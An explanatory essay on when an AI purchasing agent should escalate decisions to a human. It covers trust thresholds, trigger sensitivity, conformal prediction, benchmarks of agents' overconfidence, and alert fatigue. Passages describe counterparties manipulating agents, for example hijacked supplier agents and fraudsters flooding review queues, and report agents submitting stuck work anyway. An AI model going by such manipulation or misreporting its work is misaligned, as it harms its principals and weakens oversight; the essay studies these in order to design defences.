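Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be warier when businesses or users ask it to loosen its limits than when they ask it to tighten them. For example, a user's message may include text that supposedly comes from the business running the product. Claude should doubt that source if the text would unlock new behaviour. If the text is a request not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would accept that request from the user anyway.

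The same reasoning applies to counterparties, up to a point. If Norfield asks the purchasing agent to confirm an order with the owner before paying, the agent can do so at little risk. But a dishonest party can also exploit the agent's caution. A competitor of the shop's regular supplier might warn the agent to suspend all payments to that supplier until a human has reviewed them, or send so many requests for confirmation that the owner stops reading them. The agent should judge a request for more caution by how much complying would harm its principal.

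Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, so the shop still needs a payment limit in the harness.

An agent can also get around a restriction without meaning to, as in the earlier example of the forwarded deposit request. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution, instructs models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The new version also lists manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk.

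### Giving a counterparty more trust over time

Trust can grow gradually, although the worked example had only known and unknown suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues propose *graduated authority*, under which agents that have earned little trust face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of their transactions, while agents with a good reputation work with minimal intervention. They distinguish reputation, a public record of past conduct, from trust, a threshold that each party sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore still fall below the threshold for a high-stakes task.

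The proposal concerns agents that accept work from others. In the print shop's case, Norfield would be the low-trust agent, and the value limit would cap what the purchasing agent may risk on Norfield without asking a human.

The basic rule sets that limit at *c* ÷ (*d* × *p*). Asking a human is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds this amount, and the agent can act alone below it. For an unknown supplier with a 2% chance of fraud, the limit is about $310. If several good deliveries reduce the chance to 0.5%, the limit rises to $1,250, and at 0.1% it reaches $6,250. The limit must apply to the total amount that the shop has at risk with the supplier, or a fraudster could collect $2,000 in seven payments of less than $310.

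Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, just as a fraudster might deliver one cheap box of paper before asking for a large deposit. The shop could therefore raise the limit in proportion to the largest order Norfield has filled, rather than the number of orders.

For high-stakes work, the proposal requires more than a good reputation. An agent would get access only when a task required it and only while the task lasted, with human or third-party approval where appropriate. If its reputation dropped suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious, software would withdraw its permissions at once. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested this design. They would let short, predictable tasks of little importance skip the procedure because such tasks don't justify the overhead.

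### What the agent can do instead of asking

Besides consulting its owner, the purchasing agent could limit the risk by asking Norfield for credentials, making the deal smaller, withholding data or declining the offer.

Credentials reduce the chance of harm if they are harder for frauds to produce than for honest firms. Suppose the agent asks each unknown supplier for references from customers it can contact independently, and 95% of honest suppliers but only 10% of frauds provide them. If 20 of 1,000 unknown suppliers are frauds, two frauds and 931 honest suppliers pass, so the chance of fraud among those that pass is about 0.2%. Asking the owner about a $2,000 deposit would then prevent an average loss of only $3.43, so the agent can pay without asking her. If the agent asked only for proof of company registration, half the frauds might pass. The chance of fraud would then be about 1.1%,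 and asking the owner would still be worthwhile.

A smaller deal reduces the possible loss. If the agent orders a small batch of envelopes with a $300 deposit, the average loss from fraud falls from $40 to $6, and asking a human is no longer worth the $5 it costs. The shop gives up most of the discount for now, but it learns whether Norfield delivers. Payment on delivery would protect more of the shop's money, though Norfield would have to trust the shop.

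An agent often loses nothing by withholding data until an honest supplier would need it. Norfield needs only the name of a town to quote a delivery price, and doesn't need the full address until there is an order. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that tasks needing little background information are easier to give to less trusted agents.

Declining is the safest way to protect the shop's deposit, but it is usually a poor choice overall. If the agent rejected every unknown supplier that made an offer like Norfield's, the shop would avoid an average loss of $40 per offer but give up an average saving of $392. Declining makes sense when the request has no plausible honest purpose, or when the shop can get nearly the same terms from a supplier it knows.

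The best response depends on what the agent doesn't know. Credentials can establish who Norfield is and whether its agent may offer the discount, while a trial order is better evidence of whether the company delivers. Asking the owner helps most when she knows something the agent doesn't, for instance because another printer has told her about Norfield, or when the decision depends on how much risk she wants to take. If she sees only the message the agent has already read, she may do no better than the agent.

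### Honest newcomers

Most of the suppliers that trigger these prompts have done nothing wrong. If 1,000 unknown suppliers make the offer in the example, 980 honest ones have to wait for the owner's answer so that she can catch 16 of the 20 frauds. If she also refuses 5% of the honest offers, 49 honest suppliers lose a sale. An established competitor avoids both the delay and the refusals, even if its paper is worse. When many buyers' agents follow the same rule, a new firm may never get the orders it needs to become established.

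The rule also gives power to whoever issues credentials. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could receive standing permission for routine tasks based on their organisational membership, safety certification or reputation score. The bodies that grant memberships and certificates would decide which firms can trade without interruption. They could charge high fees or favour existing members, and a mistake in one widely used list could cut an honest firm off from thousands of buyers at once.

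Value limits answer part of this objection. Norfield can sell the shop samples and small orders without triggering a prompt, and it can build a record by doing so. The shop can also accept several kinds of evidence, such as references, payment on delivery or a certificate from any of several issuers, so that no single body controls access. Tomašev and colleagues likewise prefer decentralised markets and credentials from many sources to one central registry, which they think is unlikely to scale. But more issuers mean more careless or fraudulent ones, and the shop has to decide which to trust.

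New firms still bear part of the burden, because small orders bring in little money and a firm that must deliver before it is paid has to finance the paper itself. The shop has no reason to count these costs, because *G* includes only what the shop loses when a good deal falls through. A marketplace or regulator that cares about competition would give more weight to wrongly refused newcomers and so set a higher threshold for prompts. At a minimum, buyers should compare how often new and established suppliers cheat. If the difference is small, buyers have no good reason to treat newcomers differently.

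### Harmful parties that pass every check

An agent that sends actions to a human only when it doesn't know the other party's name will miss dishonest firms with valid papers and trusted firms whose agents have been hijacked (see the previous section).

But *p* is the chance that a particular action is harmful, and the counterparty's identity is only part of the evidence. Suppose the regular supplier's agent asks the shop to send its next $2,000 payment to a new bank account. If 5% of such requests are fraudulent, asking the owner prevents an average loss of $80, compared with $1.60 for an ordinary deposit to the same supplier. The shop's agent should therefore ask her about the change of account, however long the shop has known the supplier. She should phone the supplier on the number she already has, because the supplier's agent, if hijacked, would confirm its own request.

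Sending doubtful actions to a human doesn't help with a trusted supplier that behaves normally until it takes a deposit and disappears, because its last request is no different from the honest ones before it. With a 0.1% chance of fraud, the shop loses an average of $2 on each $2,000 deposit to a known supplier. It should accept that loss unless it can find a safeguard that costs less than the $5 cost of prompting the owner.

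## How sensitive should the trigger be?

The rule for when to ask treats the reviewer's detection rate, *d*, as a fixed number. But *d* tends to fall as the agent asks more often, because the reviewer has less time and attention for each prompt. A more sensitive trigger can therefore flag more harmful actions while the reviewer stops fewer of them.

Suppose the company that runs purchasing agents for small shops handles 10,000 encounters a month, of which 100 are harmful. It is choosing between a broad trigger, which prompts a reviewer whenever the counterparty is unverified, and a narrow one, which does so only if the action is also irreversible or costly. All the numbers are invented.

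| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful encounters flagged | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless encounters flagged | 1,980 of 9,900 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Total prompts | 2,070 | 278 |
| Share of prompts that are harmful | 4% | 29% |
| Reviewers' detection rate | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful encounters stopped | 9 | 48 |

The broad trigger flags ten more harmful encounters than the narrow one, but the company stops 39 fewer. To stop as many with the broad trigger as with the narrow one, reviewers would have to catch 53% of the harmful encounters they saw (48 ÷ 90) while reading more than seven times as many prompts.

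The result depends on the assumed drop from 60% to 10%, which is large but plausible. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) says careful review requires that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs not exceed the reviewers' available time. Suppose the company has 20 reviewer hours a month and a careful reading takes three minutes. Its reviewers can read 400 prompts a month, which is enough for the narrow trigger. Under the broad trigger, they have 35 seconds per prompt. If they read 400 prompts carefully and approve the rest unread, their detection rate falls to about 12%. Tedium may reduce it further. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) cites research showing that human operators perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common.

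If the company hired enough reviewers to keep the detection rate at 60%, the broad trigger would stop 54 harmful encounters, six more than the narrow one, but would require 1,792 extra prompts. At $5 a prompt, each additional harmful encounter stopped would cost about $1,500. That is poor value because the encounters that only the broad trigger flags are low-stakes and reversible.

Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. If the broad trigger in the example flagged all 100 harmful encounters, the share of prompts that involve harmful encounters would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Halving its false alarms instead would raise that share to 8.3%.

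### Setting a threshold in practice

A company can estimate base rates from its logs by counting how many past encounters of each kind were harmful. It must include encounters that no reviewer saw, or it will learn only about the kinds of harm its current trigger flags. Harm in those encounters is fairly easy to detect when it involves a deposit, because the shop notices when no paper arrives, but a shop may never find out that a supplier leaked its customer list. Small samples can also mislead. A shop that has dealt with 300 new suppliers without meeting a fraud can't rule out a base rate of 1%, since at that rate about one shop in 20 would also meet none.

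Next, the company weighs the cost of a miss against the cost of a false alarm, as in the previous section. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, express this trade-off as the confidence an agent needs before it acts alone:

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

If asking a human costs $5 and a wrong payment costs $2,000, the agent should be at least 99.75% sure that a payment is correct before making it without asking. This calculation assumes that the human always decides correctly.

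That threshold may still produce more prompts than anyone can read carefully, so the company also needs a cap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. It suggests tracking how long prompts wait, how many the reviewer approves per hour and how long the reviewer spends on each. If the load exceeds the cap, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

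*Queue & AI* (2026), which models a reviewer as the bottleneck in a workflow, predicts instead that the reviewer will skip more items as the queue grows. Each minute of review then delays more of the work behind it, so some items are no longer worth checking. This may be efficient when the queue grows by chance, but some counterparties can lengthen it on purpose. A fraudster could send hundreds of harmless offers so that the reviewer skips a fraudulent one. It is safer to hold actions involving unverified counterparties until a reviewer is free.

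The cap should allow for busy periods as well as average ones. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested review policies on several sets of transactions. On one set, a policy sent an average of 46% of events to reviewers but exceeded a 50% limit in about 41% of periods. In the busiest periods, it sent every event.

The company then has to measure again, because a new trigger changes both the workload and the reviewers' behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises recalibrating after significant changes to the agents, their tools or the workload. It adds that a percentage is not a policy unless it comes with the expected number of human cases. Reviewing 2% of encounters means 200 prompts a month for this company but 20,000 for one a hundred times larger. The most useful measure is the number of harmful actions stopped, which requires an estimate of the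 reviewers' detection rate. (A later section covers planted tests, which can provide one.)

### Asking when more than one answer is plausible

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) to decide when a robot should ask a human. The language models in their system, KnowNo, are long out of date, but the method works with any model that can score its options.

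In one of their examples, a user tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The cut-off and scores below are invented.

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks one of the five, as in a multiple-choice test. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score.
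3. The researchers have already collected 400 calibration cases and labelled the right option in each. For every case, they subtract the right option's score from 1, so a high result means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
4. They sort the 400 results. If the robot should succeed in 85% of cases, the cut-off is the 341st smallest result, because 85% of 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Suppose this result is 0.8.
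5. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one the user means. If the plastic bowl scores 0.9 and the metal one 0.05, only one option remains and the robot goes ahead.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its result is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. It therefore has a chance of at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%, of falling at or below the cut-off, and whenever it does, the right option is in the set. In general,

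P(the set contains the right option) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the error rate that the user accepts. If the human always picks the right option from the set, the robot also succeeds at least that often. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cut-off, to be 99% sure that the guarantee holds for the particular 400 cases the researchers happened to collect.

KnowNo can work even when the model's scores are inaccurate. GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E whatever they contained. KnowNo still reached its target with that model, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model. KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. But in a food-sorting task with several steps and a target of 75%, the robot still asked at least once in 92% of trials.

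The purchasing agent could use the same method with two possible answers, "honest" and "fraud". It would pay if only "honest" remained in the set, refuse if only "fraud" remained, and ask the owner if both did. However, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 1% of offers are fraudulent, an agent that always answers "honest" is right 99% of the time but pays every fraudster. The shop would need a variant that calibrates on frauds separately, so that "fraud" stays in the set for, say, 95% of them. This takes at least 19 known frauds, and few print shops have met that many. If the owner catches 80% of the frauds that reach her, the whole process is guaranteed to stop only 76% of frauds.

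*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that applying the method separately at each step of a multi-step task gives no guarantee for the whole run. If each of five steps had a 5% error rate, up to 25% of runs could contain an error. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating on complete sequences and giving each one the lowest score that the right option received at any step.

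### Counterparties who adapt to the trigger

The argument about ranks fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. This is a greater risk with fraud than with the robot and its bowls, because a fraudster who learns how a trigger works can change an offer to avoid it. If the shop's agent asks about every deposit above $500, fraudsters will start requesting $450, and earlier frauds will be a poor guide to the new ones.

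*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) simulates this on several datasets. In one, spammers altered their emails to look legitimate. Standard conformal prediction was supposed to include the right answer 90% of the time, but with an ordinary classifier it did so only 15% or 29% of the time, depending on how the simulated spammers chose their changes. Retraining the classifier to account for manipulation raised this to 40% or 46%.

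The repair changes the calibration step to use, for each case, the worst result across all the alterations the other party might make. This brought coverage on the spam data back to between 87% and 91%, but with the ordinary classifier it enlarged the sets by as much as 1.06 answers on average. Since there are only two possible answers, an agent using these sets would ask much more often. The repair also generally fails if the other party tries harder than the designers expected.

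Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, compare how far the data shift with how far the classifier has changed. They show that if this ratio can reach 1, no method can guarantee both the promised coverage and informative sets in every such environment, however much data it collects. Below 1 a guarantee is possible, but it takes about four times as much data at a ratio of 0.5 and 100 times as much at 0.9. The guarantee also applies only once the classifier and the people responding to it have settled into a stable pattern, which may never include a fraudster who strikes once and disappears.

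The ratio is high when adapting is easy, which is another reason to rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as customer references, rather than on the wording of a message.

### Do language-model agents know when to ask?

A company could instead leave the decision to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction would be in that type of case. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human.

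The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model was equally likely to pass a case on or handle it itself. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the larger of two Qwen3.5 models and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. Two other models would have passed on more than half of their cases even with perfect accuracy, according to the fitted trend. Neither a model's family nor its size predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. When the researchers removed the hints, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

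Telling the models the penalty for mistakes helped, especially if they also reasoned at length. With the penalty for an error set at four times that for asking, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. The smaller Qwen3.5 model's share rose from 62.0% to 78.8%. After further training on worked examples, the Qwen model made almost no mistakes, even on a task left out of the training. But the hints gave it the accuracy figure it needed, which a purchasing agent that gets an offer from Norfield doesn't have. Without the hints, the model's score dropped to about 84%.

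*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which agents had to notice missing information themselves. The researchers put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human questions, but it answered only those that addressed a gap. The table counts a task as passed if the agent solved it in at least one of three attempts.

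| Task and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Share of gaps it resolved by asking | Share of its questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
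| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The GPT models asked too few questions and built on wrong assumptions. Gemini resolved most of the gaps in the database tasks, but nearly two thirds of its questions there were useless. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

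The pass rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that resolved 60% of gaps would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only about 13% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, but it was below 62% for every model. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for useful questions and penalties for useless ones. It got better at asking and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped it with programming tasks. Newer models have replaced all four models in the table and may do better.

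Agents' own estimates of success are also unreliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but achieved it 22% of the time. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the most realistic estimates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate. Its scores were useful for ranking cases by how doubtful they were, but a user would have to recalibrate them before reading them as probabilities.

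This suggests that a company can use the model's confidence to identify the cases that look most doubtful, and use its own logs and its reviewers' capacity to set the cut-off. None of these experiments involved a dishonest counterparty, which could write its messages to make the model more confident.

### When should an agent regain its autonomy?

Suppose Norfield delivers its first small order on time. How much the shop learns depends on how often a fraudster would have delivered too. If honest suppliers always deliver and fraudsters deliver half the time, each good delivery halves the odds of fraud. If the chance of fraud starts at 2%, it falls to about 0.5% after two deliveries and less than 0.1% after five. But if every fraudster fills small orders to gain trust, the deliveries are no evidence of honesty.

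The standard for restoring autonomy should also be stricter than the standard for lowering it. Suppose the shop's agent lowers its autonomy when the estimated chance of fraud rises above 2% and regains it when the estimate falls below 2%. If a supplier's estimate moves between 1.9% and 2.1%, the agent would switch back and forth, which engineers call *flapping*. The owner would get prompts about some payments but not about similar ones, and a dishonest supplier could wait for a moment when the agent doesn't ask. The shop can avoid most of this by restoring autonomy only once the estimate falls below 0.5%. The agent will then ask a few unnecessary questions at $5 each, but that is cheap compared with losing a deposit by restoring autonomy too soon. The models in Chen's experiment also regained trust in a partner more slowly than they had first formed it.

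A cooldown, or minimum time between changes, also prevents flapping. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cooldowns and smaller adjustments to reputation scores to keep tasks from bouncing between barely qualified agents. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), a penalty on a tool's trust score disappears when an operator acknowledges it or when a quarantine period ends. A fraudster can wait out a quarantine, so the shop should make counterparties both wait and provide new evidence of good conduct.

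In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that makes authority faster to lose than to regain. The rule sets an agent's authority using a score that combines trust, stability and risk. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent loses authority immediately. The agent gains a level only after three consecutive readings at least 0.05 above the top of its current level. In 100 simulated runs with a sudden failure, this rule cut authority at once, while a rule that needed three readings to lower or raise authority took two steps longer.

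When the researchers spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, the rule cut authority in at most four of the 100 runs, because the score rarely fell far enough in a single step. On average, the agent had more authority than its score justified for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the failure phase, compared with about 10 under the other rule. A supplier whose deliveries get slightly worse every month might never trigger such a rule. The shop can fix this by also requiring a downgrade whenever the score falls below a set minimum, however slowly it got there.

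Another design makes trust easy to lose and slow to regain. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1. An anomaly cuts the score by 30%, while a normal outcome closes only 1% of the remaining gap to 1. Agents start at 0.8 by default, and an example policy for banking requires 0.8 to send money. One anomaly cuts a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8.

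The formula counts every action equally, regardless of size, so it is less strict than it seems. An agent that misbehaved once after every 100 normal actions would return to a score of about 0.85 before each offence, which is high enough to let it send money. If the normal actions were balance checks and the offences were large transfers, the score would be very misleading.

Restoring autonomy can also require a human decision. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a human explicitly approve and document every increase in autonomy, with periodic spot checks afterwards. Software could still lower autonomy automatically. But approvals add to reviewers' workload, so a company with hundreds of suppliers might reserve them for large increases, such as letting an agent pay deposits above $1,000 on its own.

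### Records built on small deals

Any rule that rewards a good record gives fraudsters a reason to build one. Suppose a fraudster buys real paper elsewhere and resells it to the shop, losing $10 on each $50 order. If five good deliveries raise the limit on unapproved deposits to $6,250, as the earlier calculations suggest, the fraudster can lose $50 on those orders and then steal a $6,250 deposit.

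The fraud becomes more expensive if the shop never risks more than, say, twice the largest order Norfield has filled. A fraudster who starts with a $50 order must then fill six orders, worth $3,150 in total, before the shop will risk $3,200. At the same 20% loss, those orders cost the fraudster $630. The fraud takes longer and earns less, but still makes a profit of $2,570.

To make the fraud unprofitable, the shop must keep the limit below what a fraudster would spend building the record. At a 20% loss, Norfield would need to fill $10,000 of orders before the shop's agent could pay a $2,000 deposit without asking. An honest supplier might need years to sell that much to one small shop. A more practical rule is for the agent to ask the owner about the first order that is much larger than any before it, however good the supplier's record is.

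A fraudster can also use one good public record to defraud many buyers at once. It could collect $600 deposits from 50 shops on the same day, and each shop would see only an ordinary request from a reputable supplier. A marketplace or payment company that sees all 50 requests could cap the total deposits.

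## What has alert fatigue done in computer security?

The comparison between a broad and a narrow trigger relied on the assumption that reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful actions when they get more prompts. One reason to expect this is *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to warnings after receiving many of them, most of them useless. Computer security has a long record of this problem because professionals and ordinary users have had to respond to automated warnings for decades.

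### Analysts and their alerts

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers and networks for attacks. Monitoring tools alert the team to suspicious activity, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who do this work and then interviewed 21 at seven centres. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and two disagreed. Some respondents at large organisations received more than 100,000 alerts a day with fewer than 20 analysts. That is over 5,000 alerts per analyst, or about one every six seconds of an eight-hour shift.

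The 99% in the paper's title comes from a single analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team had to look at them anyway. Estimates from other centres varied widely. One survey respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

The interviews also showed that analysts use "false positive" for two kinds of alert. Some come from badly written detection rules. One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. But the analysts attributed most false positives to *benign triggers*, alerts that correctly describe something harmless. For example, a tool may report that a company runs an outdated and vulnerable version of Java when the company already knows this and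 has accepted the risk.

Both kinds count as false alarms here but need different remedies. A better detection rule would fix the drop table case, but analysts can recognise a benign trigger only if they know the organisation. Analysts at one centre, for example, investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before they learned that the customer had just bought that company.

Many approval prompts will be benign triggers, meaning correct reports of harmless events. If the print shop's agent reports that Norfield, a new supplier, wants a deposit, the report is correct even when Norfield is honest. Better recognition of new suppliers would not prevent the prompt, but the shop could prevent it by telling the agent that the owner has visited Norfield's warehouse and wants to buy from the firm.

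The double meaning of "false positive" may also explain a disagreement among researchers. Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who count only the tool's mistakes as false positives could sincerely say this even if they dismiss benign triggers all day.

Some analysts also raise too many alerts on purpose. Several interviewed analysts worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks, and they described pressure to report anything suspicious to the customer, for fear of looking incompetent or being fined. A company that sells purchasing agents has a similar incentive, because if its agent asks about everything, the company can blame the shop's owner for any fraud she approves.

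Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, mostly at security firms in the UK, so their numbers describe these centres rather than the industry. One centre's logs give a firmer idea of volume. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts that one centre recorded between 2018 and 2022, or about 79,000 a day. The centre protects a supercomputing institute at the University of Illinois. In a talk on the study, Yang (2024) compared these alerts with 227 reports of true attacks from 2002 to 2022, about 11 a year. At that rate, there were roughly 2.5 million alerts for every reported attack, so a team in this position has to let software dismiss nearly all of them.

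Analysts can still be fairly accurate about the alerts they do examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alerts from their own workplace. In 83% of cases, the employees correctly judged whether an alert indicated a real problem, but they could rarely justify their judgment correctly. This makes their skill harder to check and to teach to a new colleague or an AI model.

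Only two of the 20 survey respondents in Alahmadi and colleagues' study used tools based on machine learning. One analyst expected such tools to raise many false alarms, because people don't behave the same way every day. A current language model with access to a company's records could find that a customer had just made an acquisition and dismiss the resulting alert. But analysts would never see the attacks that the model wrongly dismissed, just as a reviewer never sees the frauds that a trigger misses.

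### The alerts at Target

In late 2013, criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from Target, a US retail chain. Months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector from the security company FireEye, and it detected the criminals' malware.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and published expert analyses, reconstructs the breach. The attackers got into Target's network with login details they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor, which used the network for billing and project management. By 30 November, they had infected most of the chain's tills with software that copied card data. That day they also installed software to send the data out, and FireEye's detector raised an alert. Target's security team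 in Bangalore alerted headquarters in Minneapolis, according to the Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014). Headquarters did not act. The detector raised more alerts on 2 December, when the attackers updated their software. The attackers began sending the data out that day and continued for about two weeks. Target learned of the theft on 12 December from the US Department of Justice.

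There is little evidence that alert fatigue caused Target's failure to act on the alert, though writers on the subject often cite the case. A Target spokeswoman mentioned the "vast number of technical events" that the company logs each week, but the Senate staff wrote only that the team could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. The spokeswoman also said the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up" (*Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). So someone apparently looked at the alert and misjudged it.

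The alert gave them little help because its name, "malware.binary", could describe almost any malicious program. The detector could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had switched this function off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that this is common, because security teams that see many false positives don't trust their tools to act alone when doing so might disrupt the business. False alarms can therefore weaken a defence even if analysts remain attentive.

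Target also had security weaknesses unrelated to how it handled alerts. It rarely required small contractors to use two-factor authentication, and it appears to have separated its billing system poorly from the systems that handled card data. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, nevertheless considered the attack preventable and blamed the company's response to the alerts. The first alert came before any card data had left the network, so acting on it could have prevented the theft despite these weaknesses.

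### Why some browser warnings work better than others

Unlike an analyst's alert, an approval prompt holds an action until someone decides. Browser warnings work this way too. When a browser suspects a website is dangerous, it shows a full-page warning, and the user must either leave or click through.

Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) measured how people responded to 25,405,944 security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Earlier laboratory studies had found that most people ignored browser warnings, but many participants in one study said they had clicked through because they felt safe in a laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt instead counted decisions made during normal browsing by people who had agreed to share usage data. The table shows how often these users clicked through.

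| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The third type, the certificate warning, is the closest to an agent's prompt about an unverified counterparty. A browser confirms a website's identity by checking its certificate, a signed record issued by an organisation that the browser trusts. The check can fail because an attacker is impersonating the site or because the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set it up badly, and the browser usually can't tell which. On the whole, users paid more attention to malware and phishing warnings, which makes sense because those warnings come from a list of known dangerous sites that is almost always right.

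Chrome's users clicked through identity warnings twice as often as Firefox's, and the reliability of the warnings doesn't explain the difference. One of several explanations Akhawe and Felt considered was that Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but they doubted that this mattered much. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet Chrome's users still clicked through more often. Most people seem to decide once and then click as often as necessary. A print shop that makes its owner press "approve" three times would probably gain little.

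Chrome also blocked access when the identity check failed for certain important sites, such as PayPal. Firefox mostly let its users decide, so its figures included more warnings about sites where people are likely to be careful. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers. Wording and pictures may also have contributed, since Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.

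Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose a user leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Firefox would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome would show ten and record 90%, although the user did the same thing. An agent's *approval rate*, the share of prompts that the reviewer allows, would also depend on how often the agent asks. An agent that asks about every order from an approved supplier will have a higher approval rate than one that asks only about the first order, even if the reviewer is equally careful with both.

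Chrome's repeated warnings may also have taught people to stop reading them. The most common identity error, a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust, made up 56% of Chrome's identity warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time. They clicked through the less common warnings about expired certificates 57.4% of the time. They also dismissed the more common warning faster, with about half of the click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of fatigue. Another possible explanation is that untrusted issuers surprised people less, because Chrome shows the same warning on every visit to such a site, whereas an expired certificate was valid before.

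Where the information appeared also made a difference. Chrome named the specific error in the main text of its warning, and click-through rates varied by up to 24 percentage points between errors. Firefox named the error in a second window, which people saw only after they had started to click through. Between 78% and 88% of them continued, whatever the error was. Almost nobody opened the links to further details in either browser. If Norfield's bank account belongs to someone else, the prompt to the print shop's owner should state that in the first line.

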